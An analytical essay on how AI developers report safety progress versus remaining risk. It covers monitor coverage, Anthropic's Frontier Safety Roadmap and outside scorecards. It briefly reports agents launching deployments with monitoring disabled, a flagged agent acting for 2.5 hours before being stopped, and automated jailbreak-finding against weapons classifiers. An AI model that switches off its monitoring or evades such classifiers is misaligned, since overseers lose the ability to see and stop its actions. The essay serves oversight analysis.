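# Reporting Safety Progress and Reporting the Risk That Remains

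## What a safety report can measure

Companies that run dangerous technology, from chemical plants to advanced AI systems, report on safety to their boards, to regulators and sometimes to the public. They can report what their safety program has done or how much harm could still happen. For example, the board of an AI developer might read in its quarterly papers, "We launched the monitoring system on schedule." It might also read, "A third of agent actions go unchecked." (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction.) Both statements can be true at once, but a director who reads only the first will probably assume that the monitor checks most of what matters.

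### From activity to harm avoided

Evaluators of government programs have a standard way to separate such statements. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sorts performance measures by whether they address a program's staff and money (inputs), its activities (process), its products and services (outputs) or the results of those products and services (outcomes). *Logic Models* (McLaughlin and Jordan, 1998) gives the example of a research program, in which doing the research is an activity and the reports written for other researchers are outputs. The *Program Evaluation Logic Model* from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research arm, lists the number of meetings held as an output and changes in people's skills or behavior as outcomes.

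Reports on safety work need to distinguish more steps between output and outcome, because a safeguard can exist without working, and can work in one part of a company while another part lacks it. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter, a permission check or a review. A surface is one route by which people use models, such as a public product, an internal coding tool or a platform for contractors. Exposure is the activity through which harm could occur, weighted by how much harm it could do. These terms are used to describe six steps from output to outcome.

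| Link | The board's monitoring system as an example | Reports that describe this link |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Six engineers and a computing budget | Milestones, occasionally |
| Activity | The engineers build the monitor; staff follow a procedure for reviewing its alerts | Milestones; maturity levels |
| Control in place | The monitor is running | Milestones |
| Control that works on a given surface | On the internal coding tool, the monitor reads agents' actions and picks out harmful ones | Control coverage; incident counts, where the control failed |
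| Exposure removed | Harmful actions stop before they do damage | Control coverage, if weighted by possible harm and by how well the control works |
| Harm avoided | Damage that would have happened does not | Statements of remaining risk; incident counts, for the harm that happened anyway |

A safety report can measure five things. A milestone is a planned piece of safety work that a company reports as done, late or dropped. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated milestones. A maturity level grades how established and consistent an organization's safety processes are. Control coverage is the share of activity, or of exposure, to which a control applies. An incident is a detected event in which harm occurred or a control failed. Remaining risk, which risk managers call residual risk, is the harm expected after accounting for controls. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports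 attempt to assess this risk for catastrophic harms.

A monitor can cover most of what a developer's agents do and still remove a much smaller share of the exposure, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agents take 900,000 actions a day, split evenly among a public product, an internal coding tool and a contractor platform. The monitor runs on the first two, so it covers two thirds of actions, and in tests it stops 80% of the harmful actions it reads. If harmful actions are equally common and equally damaging everywhere, the monitor removes 2/3 × 0.8, or about 53%, of the exposure. If the contractor platform instead carries half the exposure, because agents there can change customers' live systems, the figure drops to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, even though the monitor, its launch date and the number of actions are the same. In general, the share of exposure removed is a sum over surfaces of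 each surface's share of the exposure, times the fraction of that exposure the control reaches, times the fraction of the harm it stops there.

Stopping harm also takes time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end for another 2.5 hours. The monitor worked on that surface, but the agent could still act until the run ended.

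People in older industries know that a safety control can be in place and still not work. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that most systems deteriorate over time, and that the failures found after a major accident often surprise senior managers who sincerely believed the controls were working as designed.

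### Why reports cluster at the early links

Early links are easy to count because a launch has a date and a training course has an attendance list. Measuring what share of harmful actions a monitor stops takes more work, because someone has to build a test, plant harmful actions in it and record which ones the monitor stops.

They are also under management's control. GAO's glossary *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* notes that a program's own managers typically carry out performance measurement. A manager can promise to launch a monitor by June, but nobody can promise that no agent will misbehave in July, so a careful manager will tend to choose targets like the launch date, without any intent to mislead.

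The early links between a program and its intended result also change quickly. GAO's *Program Evaluation* examined five federal programs that worked by giving people information. The programs mostly assessed short-term and intermediate effects, because any change in behavior would come after people had gone home or back to work, where it was hard to observe. Results are even harder to measure for safety programs, because the result they are meant to produce is that an event does not happen.

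AI developers' reports on their own research show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which describes how coding agents speed up the company's work, has sections on inputs, process and outputs, but none on outcomes. The outputs section covers lines of code changed, experiments run and a capability index. The report is about research speed, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI measures safety, but the same counting habits are likely to carry over to safety reporting.

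Cost may be a weaker excuse for not measuring safety than it seems. HSE found that chemical companies usually already collect the data needed for good safety indicators, for purposes such as quality control. They lack someone to assemble the data into a picture of the risk.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers call a measure taken before harm occurs a leading indicator and one taken afterward a lagging indicator. In the chemical industry, a typical leading indicator is the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule. A matching lagging indicator is the number of times such equipment broke down from wear. HSE also counts a near miss as a lagging indicator if an important control failed, even if nobody was hurt.

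HSE recommends setting both leading and lagging indicators for every critical control, which is useful mainly when their results conflict. If the leading indicators look poor while the lagging one looks fine, the company is probably measuring something too far from the control that matters. HSE gives the example of counting completed induction training when the plant's safety depends on competence at one particular process. If the leading indicators are all on target but failures continue, the control itself probably does not work. The Government of Western Australia's *Health and safety leading and lagging performance indicators* explains rules that require operators to specify both kinds.

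Most links in the chain yield leading indicators, such as milestones, maturity levels and control coverage, which come before harm. Incident counts come after it. A statement of remaining risk is a forecast that can draw on both. Readers can't tell from the word "leading" how closely a measure is tied to harm avoided, since it applies to both a training attendance figure and a tested detection rate.

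A company can use leading indicators and still be watching the wrong hazard. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) separates these issues in discussing the Baker panel, which examined BP's safety management. The panel criticized BP for using measures of personal safety as if they measured process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases), and for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins argues that the panel sometimes confused these two problems, since either type of hazard can have leading and lagging measures. Similarly, an AI developer could have excellent leading indicators of how well a chatbot refuses dangerous questions and still know little about agents that can edit the company's training code.

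The Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) advises that lagging measures record what has already happened and leading measures give a chance to act, but that neither predicts the future. In *Performance Indicators*, Whewell (2012) gave an offshore regulator's perspective at a US hearing on safety indicators. Whewell thought the argument over which indicators are leading was often a distraction, and that control of major hazards improves only through what boards and senior managers do with the numbers.

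### Safety frameworks and the people who read reports

Much of the reporting on AI safety is based on safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which severe AI risks they assess and what safeguards they apply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. A framework is a plan, so publishing one is an early step. Whether its safeguards work in every product and interface is a separate matter for the company to report later.

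Several groups read what follows, and they have different things to decide.

Managers decide what to fix next and whom to assign to it. Knowing that a milestone is late is useful to them in itself, because they can still do something about it. HSE wants managers' figures on a single sheet that shows every deviation from target. It also wants the management team, rather than the person who does the work, to set how much slippage triggers attention from above.

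A board decides whether the company should accept its current risk and release the model, delay the release, or spend more on controls first. HSE calls directors and senior managers "the main customers for risk assurance information". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes board members among those who need assurance about how a developer uses its own models.

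Regulators and governments decide whether to inspect, order changes or step in during an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues list some of the decisions now under discussion in the United States, including containment protocols for AI systems, emergency orders and limits on the pace of development. They argue that a containment protocol could fail if the drafters did not know how much of a company's research its AI agents already run.

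Customers decide whether to let an agent into their systems and what access to give it. A company-wide average is of little use to them if the product they buy runs on the surface with the weakest controls.

The public has to decide, through politics, what development it will accept and how fast. The developers acknowledge that the public is one of their readers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, holds that transparency about specific risks, incidents and safeguards is necessary but not sufficient, because people also need to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies. That month Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three figures for the public, third parties and governments, including one on how well people oversee agents'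 actions. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paper came days after the company's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, and that one stated aim was to give society a chance to decide how to use the information.

### Why agents are harder to cover

Unlike a chemical company, which knows how many tanks it has, an AI developer may have trouble counting its agents, and the number will change within an hour.

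Pistillo and colleagues collected figures that the companies had published. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and in November OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. People cannot read everything these agents produce. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, the only one this calculation covers, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. That is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million, so the main control on the rest is another AI system.

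Agents also start other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's current agents as able to run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and Wheatley writes of agents handing dozens of tasks to sub-agents. A developer that attaches its monitor to the session an employee opened has to make sure that every session started from it is monitored too. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If the coverage figure comes from the monitor's own logs, those deployments are missing from both the total and the part examined, so they don't lower the reported percentage.

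Agents also differ in their permissions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that could shape how the company trains and tests its next model. Each might take a thousand actions a day, so their action counts would be the same despite the difference in potential harm. Weighting actions by exposure would fix this in principle, but someone would have to know what each agent can access and judge how bad its misuse would be.

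Finally, developers use their agents internally before anyone outside sees them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), this internal use helps determine which systems the public later gets, and when. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was widely used internally during the later stages of its development. Reports timed to a product launch come too late to inform outsiders during that period. Pistillo and colleagues write that developers' model reports cover individual models at public release and leave out how the company uses agents in its own research. Regulators cannot easily fill the gap because they have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls the problem circular because regulators need information that developers could only be compelled to provide if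 oversight were already in place.

### Five positions on what to report

People who accept all of this still disagree about which figures a developer should put first. Advocates of milestones want dated commitments, because outsiders can see whether the company kept them. Advocates of maturity levels would grade the organization's processes, because they think sound processes will also deal with unforeseen hazards. Supporters of control coverage want the share of agent activity or exposure that each control reaches on each surface, with the total stated. Those who would count incidents consider events better evidence than plans, and want developers to publish what went wrong and how often. Others want developers to estimate, however roughly, the harm still expected after all their controls, because that is the risk a board or government has to accept or refuse.

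## The case for reporting milestones

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, alongside a rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Roadmap sets goals in four areas: security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure models do not cause harm of their own accord) and policy. Anthropic has since kept a public log of changes to these goals, which outsiders can use to test the case for milestones against what one developer did with them.

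### Why publish dates

Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing the Roadmap will be a "forcing function" that gets people in different departments, under different managers, to work together, which many of the goals require. The company also wants publication to encourage other developers to release similar lists and to show policymakers and customers where safety practices are heading.

A public deadline plausibly makes it easier for a safety team to get help from colleagues. For example, a security team that wants to isolate part of the company's network needs help from research engineers, who have their own deadlines and lose little if the security work slips. The team has a better claim on the engineers' time once the company has promised the public a result by September.

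As evidence, Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on ASL-3, a package of protections against the theft of its models and their misuse for chemical and biological weapons. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, write that the earlier policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model reached the next capability level before the required protections were ready. They doubt that Anthropic would have paused. Even so, a delay in ASL-3 could in principle have held up a model, whereas missing a Roadmap deadline causes the company some embarrassment.

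Target dates also let outsiders check a company's progress without access to its systems. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives former goals with their original wording, target dates and, for most, how confident the company was of success. Williams and Freund think the Roadmap makes it easier to judge how realistic Anthropic's plans are and how far they have progressed. The public version has redactions, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) receive the full text.

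Milestones are most useful for safeguards that do not exist yet. A monitor under construction covers 0% of agent actions until it launches. Its coverage figure is therefore the same whether the project is on schedule or has no staff, and an incident count doesn't show the difference either. A board that wants to step in before the launch date can only check progress against the schedule.

### The record, goal by goal

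Anthropic started with eight goals. By October 19 it had declared four complete, retired one and added two. The table below shows how far each of the original eight had moved along the chain from resources to harm avoided.

| Goal | First target date | Status in late November 2026 | Furthest point reached, on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Complete | Activity |
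| "Moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026, to begin | Complete | Control in place for internal model traffic; otherwise mostly prototypes |
| Policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Complete | Activity |
| Alignment ("Upholding Claude's Constitution") | October 1, 2026 | Retired | Controls in place, one of which no longer runs routinely |
| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Complete | Tested method for finding weaknesses in a control |
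| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Open | No result reported |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | January 1, 2027 | Open | No result reported |
| General security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, widened in October | No result reported |

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects their sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. One of its goals was to write an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. Staff sent the report to leadership on March 29, three days early. Anthropic had promised to either publish a follow-up goal within six weeks or announce that it would not, and on May 5 it announced that it would not. It said that it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would push the work forward.

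That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that such work gets done because of public goals. A reader judging exposure would want to know what share of usage Anthropic cannot examine afterward. The goal did not require that figure, and writing a report would not by itself have changed the share.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced on its policy page that it had "achieved two of the goals" on the Roadmap. One was the data retention report. The other, on moonshot security, was to choose and start one to three ambitious projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic chose two.

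The first project was a small trial of research under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. The first phase, due on May 15, was to list the components needed and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 because it wanted to use the resources for its general security goal, where it expected a greater safety benefit. It also said that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

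This may well have been the right decision. If the general security work protected the models sooner, the choice reduced exposure, even though a milestone record shows it as a delay of four and a half months. In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the project. It had built prototype environments and started putting some of the inventoried controls into production, but it had not focused on physical controls, "in favor of other work". On the same day it added datacenter physical security to the general security goal, which is due in July 2027.

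The Roadmap is clearest about what a control covers in its account of the second project. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would help expose an attacker who had altered the model. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, the text its models process and produce inside the company. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault, though that is little evidence of how well it would work against a skilled attacker.

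**Policy.** Anthropic met this goal with its own Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), which proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose risks and incidents. It also calls for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber attacks. Any effect on exposure depends on what governments do with the proposals.

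Under its alignment goal, Anthropic would keep the public version of Claude's Constitution, which describes how its models should behave, in step with the version it trains on. It would also check a sample of training data against the Constitution and test its models' alignment with methods that include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic originally had 90 days from an internal update to the Constitution to update the public version. In July it made a change that it called a clarification, and the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the internal update, which is normally later.

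Anthropic retired the goal in October. It had done much of the work, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. This is a sensible way to treat a control. A report that covered only milestones would have recorded just the check's launch. But the check could have found nothing new because there was nothing more to find or because it was weak, and Anthropic does not report planting bad examples to find out which. Retiring the goal also left alignment as the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal.

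Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The targets were classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons.

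Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The test used eight questions that the classifiers should have blocked and three generations of classifiers from Anthropic's live products, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

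The result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are not independent. But even if the three results on each question always came out the same way, a system no better than the best human would win on all eight only about once in 256 tries. However, the comparison does not fully test the goal, which also covered chemical weapons. The best entry on each question also only partly represents the whole crowd, whose members may together have found a wider variety of jailbreaks. Anthropic itself made the judgment that its findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

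This is the only completed goal that includes a test of effect, and the test measures whether the system can find weaknesses. To beat the human entries, the system had to get at least partway past filters that Anthropic was using in its products. Exposure falls later, if Anthropic changes the filters to block those attacks and confirms that the attacks no longer work. A success rate for each of the three generations would show whether the filters are getting harder to beat. Anthropic's October update gives no such rates, though the company plans a longer account.

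Two of the open goals raise problems that meeting them won't resolve. The automated investigations will start with possible cyberattacks on "a subset of product surfaces", so Anthropic could meet that goal while most of its surfaces go without them. The general security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, but Anthropic writes in the same passage that security depends on the weakest link, and the unfinished items could include it. The "eyes on everything" goal, to record and analyze all critical AI development inside the company, is a coverage target with a deadline.

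Anthropic was "highly confident" of writing the data retention report and of starting the moonshot projects. It was only moderately confident of meeting the red-teaming goal, which it called a research problem. A company that cared mostly about meeting all its goals would choose more like the first two, which reveal the least about the risk that remains.

### When the danger comes before the date

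The Roadmap sets fixed dates for its goals, although the risks those goals address depend on how fast AI improves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes several Roadmap goals in the company's plan for when AI dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that such acceleration was plausible as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then.

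Anthropic reported meeting the threshold sooner, in a November 10 filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones. The evaluation nonprofit METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR lean toward thinking that those models had not crossed it.

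On November 10, the deadline for the "eyes on everything" goal was still more than seven weeks away, and Anthropic had retired the alignment goal three weeks earlier. No open goal was late. A director who followed only the schedule would have had no reason to worry, even though Anthropic judged that the situation the goals were meant to prepare for had already begun.

The Roadmap can also miss large safety decisions. As of November 24 its log had no entry later than October 19. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. The pause probably did more to limit public exposure to new models than any completed goal, and it had never been a milestone. (When Anthropic updated its policy page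 on December 2, 2026, the July version of the framework was still the current one.)

### Goals that are not commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals and "not hard commitments". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), sees little difference between the two, because he thinks the policy's commitments don't bind the company either. He calls the Roadmap mostly very high level, with some good details.

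Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. That commitment would cover only resources, the first link in the chain, but an auditor could easily verify it.

Some of the goals are also hard to fail. Anthropic could keep its promise on data retention either by publishing a new goal or by announcing that there would be none. One of the two policy goals it added in October has the same structure. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic will publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to propose one. The other goal is a proposal, due December 15, on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation on both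 subjects on November 30 in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

One reasonable defense of goals without penalties is that penalties would push a company toward easy targets. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy, under which declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The Roadmap's log includes admissions that reflect poorly on Anthropic, including the neglected physical controls and the thinner testing of alignment arguments. Outsiders know about both because Anthropic chose to write them down. Although outsiders can check dates themselves, they have to rely on the company's judgment that a goal was "broadly achieved".

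There is little evidence on whether other developers do anything similar. In early 2026, Williams and Freund hoped that the other companies with safety frameworks would adopt Roadmaps too, which suggests that they knew of no equivalent at the time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may have published one since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* posts report progress publicly, but mainly on the speed of research.

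### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, workplace safety researchers Rae and Provan (2019) offer a general explanation for why organizations report activity. They define safety work as activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. Organizations use evidence of safety work as a substitute because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure.

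They divide safety work into four kinds:

- Social safety work affirms that people value safety. An example is the "safety moment" with which some companies open their meetings.
- Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organization is safe, as when a contractor writes down a work method because an inspector will ask for it.
- Administrative safety work sets up rules and keeps the management system running.
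- Physical safety work changes the tools or the surroundings in which people do their jobs.

The essay *smoke screen safety* rejects the whole scheme, arguing that safety consists of helping people tackle risk and that none of the four kinds describes this.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, looked for the four kinds in practice. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals about their tasks every month for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing. The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and the researchers found no work directed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was for. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, those aims took priority.

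Twelve people are a small sample. Safety professionals in most industries advise the people who run the operation, while safety engineers at an AI developer often build the controls themselves, so more of their work is probably physical in this sense. In the Roadmap, the data retention report is administrative work, the policy framework is demonstrated work, and signing internal traffic is close to physical work because it changes the systems the models run on. Publishing the Roadmap is also demonstrated work, since its intended readers include policymakers and customers.

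Rae and Provan accept that safety work may contribute to the safety of work, and they do not conclude that organizations should stop doing it. They also argue that an organization that did none could not convince others it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its business. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Rae went further and said that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but that it is very hard to show which piece of it did. He also said that regulators end up checking safety work anyway because much of the real work happens out of sight. Some of the road crews who maintain water systems are so hard to find that even their own company has to phone the supervisor to locate them, and inspectors would have at least as much trouble observing the work of AI agents.

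Rae judges a safety activity by tracing the steps through which it is supposed to make someone safer and asking whether each step is believable. For Anthropic's data retention report to make anyone safer, leadership would have to read it and change the rules, the company would have to keep records of more of its riskiest usage, and investigators would have to use those records to catch misuse sooner. Anthropic could set a dated goal for each step. The last step would need a test like the one Anthropic wrote for red-teaming, in which it specified in advance which comparison would count as success.

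## The case for maturity levels and framework scores

A maturity level grades an organization's routine practices, so it stays useful for longer than a milestone, which has little use once the company has met it. Software contractors and electric utilities used maturity models long before AI developers had safety frameworks.

### How a maturity model works

A maturity model is a grid with areas of work down one side and levels across the top. Each cell lists the practices an organization must perform to reach that level in that area. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), or C2M2, is a typical example. It is voluntary and contains more than 350 practices in 10 areas, including access control, incident response and equipment management.

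An organization grades itself in a workshop of staff and managers, which the department designed to take about a day for one business function. The participants agree on whether the organization has implemented each practice fully, largely, partially or not at all. Only "fully" and "largely" count. The evidence is therefore mostly what the participants know and are willing to admit. The organization receives a separate level for each area, from 0 to 3, rather than a single total.

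| Level | How established the practices are | Example: the inventory of computer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organization does not perform all the initial practices | No list of important equipment |
| 1 | It performs them, perhaps only because one person takes the initiative | A list, in any form, of the equipment the function depends on |
| 2 | It documents them and gives them adequate resources | Adds other equipment an attacker could exploit, ranks it all and records details such as its owner |
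| 3 | Policy requires them, skilled people are responsible for them, and someone tracks whether they work | A complete list, which staff update when systems change |

The levels are cumulative, so the grading is strict. The area that includes this inventory has 36 practices. An organization that performed 35 of them but let engineers change equipment without approval would be at level 0.

An AI developer could use the same grid for its agents. At level 1 it would list the agents it depends on most, and at level 3 it would list all of them and update the list whenever an agent started another agent. However, organizations usually apply C2M2 to one line of business or one key process of their choosing. A developer could honestly report level 3 for its public product even if nobody had assessed its contractor platform.

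The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. An organization at the bottom tier deals with cyber risk case by case, and one at the top adjusts its practices as it learns from events and warning signs. In version 1.1 (2018), NIST wrote that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels," though they look much like them. It judged success by whether an organization achieved the security outcomes it had set for itself, whatever its tier. In version 2.0 (2024), NIST advises organizations to use the tiers to complement their method of managing risk, not to replace it. It encourages them to move to a higher tier when the risks or legal demands are greater, or when the reduction in risk justifies the cost.

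The Department of Energy warns that aiming for the top level in every area may not be the best use of money. A board that is told the company is at Tier 3 learns how the company manages risk, but not how much risk remains.

### Why grade processes

The main argument for grading processes is that the worst harms are too rare to count. Suppose a company has a catastrophe every three and a third years on average. It still has about a 5% chance of going ten years without one, so even such a record is weak evidence that its risk is low. AI developers have run capable agents for far less than a decade, but an assessor can find out this week whether anyone at the company tests its filters on a schedule and fixes any problems.

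Good processes may also protect against hazards nobody has foreseen, and they are more likely to continue through a bad quarter. The Department of Energy concedes that experienced, talented people can get excellent results without a formal process, but it worries that the organization learns little from them, so others find the results hard to repeat. It expects that a company will keep following a deeply ingrained practice under stress. This seems especially relevant to AI developers, which are growing quickly and releasing models under commercial pressure. If only one engineer knows how to investigate the monitor's alerts, the control may fail when that engineer changes teams.

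A shared list of practices also makes developers easier to compare. Each developer chooses its own milestones, so two companies that each met four out of five may have done very different amounts of work. If both answer the same 350 questions, a customer or regulator can at least see where they differ.

A profile also helps a board decide where to spend. Under C2M2, the organization sets a target level for each area, compares it with the current level and ranks the gaps by importance and cost. A profile might show that access control is at level 1 against a target of 3, which is closer to a budget request than an incident count showing that three agents exceeded their permissions last quarter.

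C2M2 is more useful for making spending decisions than for comparing organizations. According to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* web page, the department never collects or shares data from the self-evaluations it helps organizations carry out. That probably encourages candor, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to compare. Outside groups that score AI developers do publish their results, but they have to rely mostly on what the companies have written.

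### Scoring the written framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. The paper grades the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth 25% of the total score: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

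A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it addresses it. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of importance and averaged the results. Two of them did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and they published the reasons for all 780 scores.

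Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied its peers' best-scoring provision on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain many of the low scores. The gap between this combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%.

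The researchers based Anthropic's score for safeguards against misuse on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, rather than on the 2026 rewrite.

| What the framework should contain | Weight | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely defined safeguards for every risk threshold | 60% | 50% | Detailed for the basic protections (ASL-2), but only broad criteria for the stronger ones (ASL-3) |
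| Proof that the safeguards are sufficient | 40% | 25% | Describes a process of test attacks, but gives no evidence in advance that the safeguards will pass |

The result is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%. Anthropic could have received a higher score here for a strong outside verification process, but it scored only 10% for that. Safeguards against misuse make up 35% of the score for mitigation measures. That score is half of the score for treating risks, which is a quarter of the total. The safeguards therefore count for about 4.4% of the total, and Anthropic's 40% contributed 1.75 of its 34 points.

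Calculating this score didn't require testing any safeguards, although Anthropic was already offering models under its ASL-3 protections. With the policy unchanged, the score would have stayed at 40% whether Anthropic had switched off every filter or the filters had stopped every attack.

Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework describes a process, and they acknowledge that a company could satisfy their criteria with a process that is badly calibrated or ineffective. A company could also ignore its own framework, and they give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public report on the model and its tests) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

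The method is much better at detecting changes in what a company promises. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework stated that the company would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe. Version 3.0 states that it "may" update them if monitoring suggests a need. It also replaces the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". Both changes lowered the company's scores. Such edits can matter legally because vague promises are harder to violate, and California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

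Rankings depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Meta got 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it also includes evidence such as safety research. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and that placing probably deserves less weight.

### The AI Safety Index

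The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to June 3. Seven experts graded each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Readers therefore can't retrace how a total was reached, as they can with the weights that Stelling and colleagues published.

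The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4) and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's summary table shows no grade above D+ for existential safety, which covers whether companies have credible plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

The grades depend partly on how models behave, since the evidence includes benchmark results, and partly on what companies report about themselves. Companies filled in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) for an earlier edition of the index. It had 34 questions, mostly multiple-choice, and companies could skip any of them. About half were about whistleblowing, such as whether the company's policy allows anonymous reports.

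A good answer to such a question does not show that employees feel able to speak up. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. A count of written commitments would not have reflected that enforcement.

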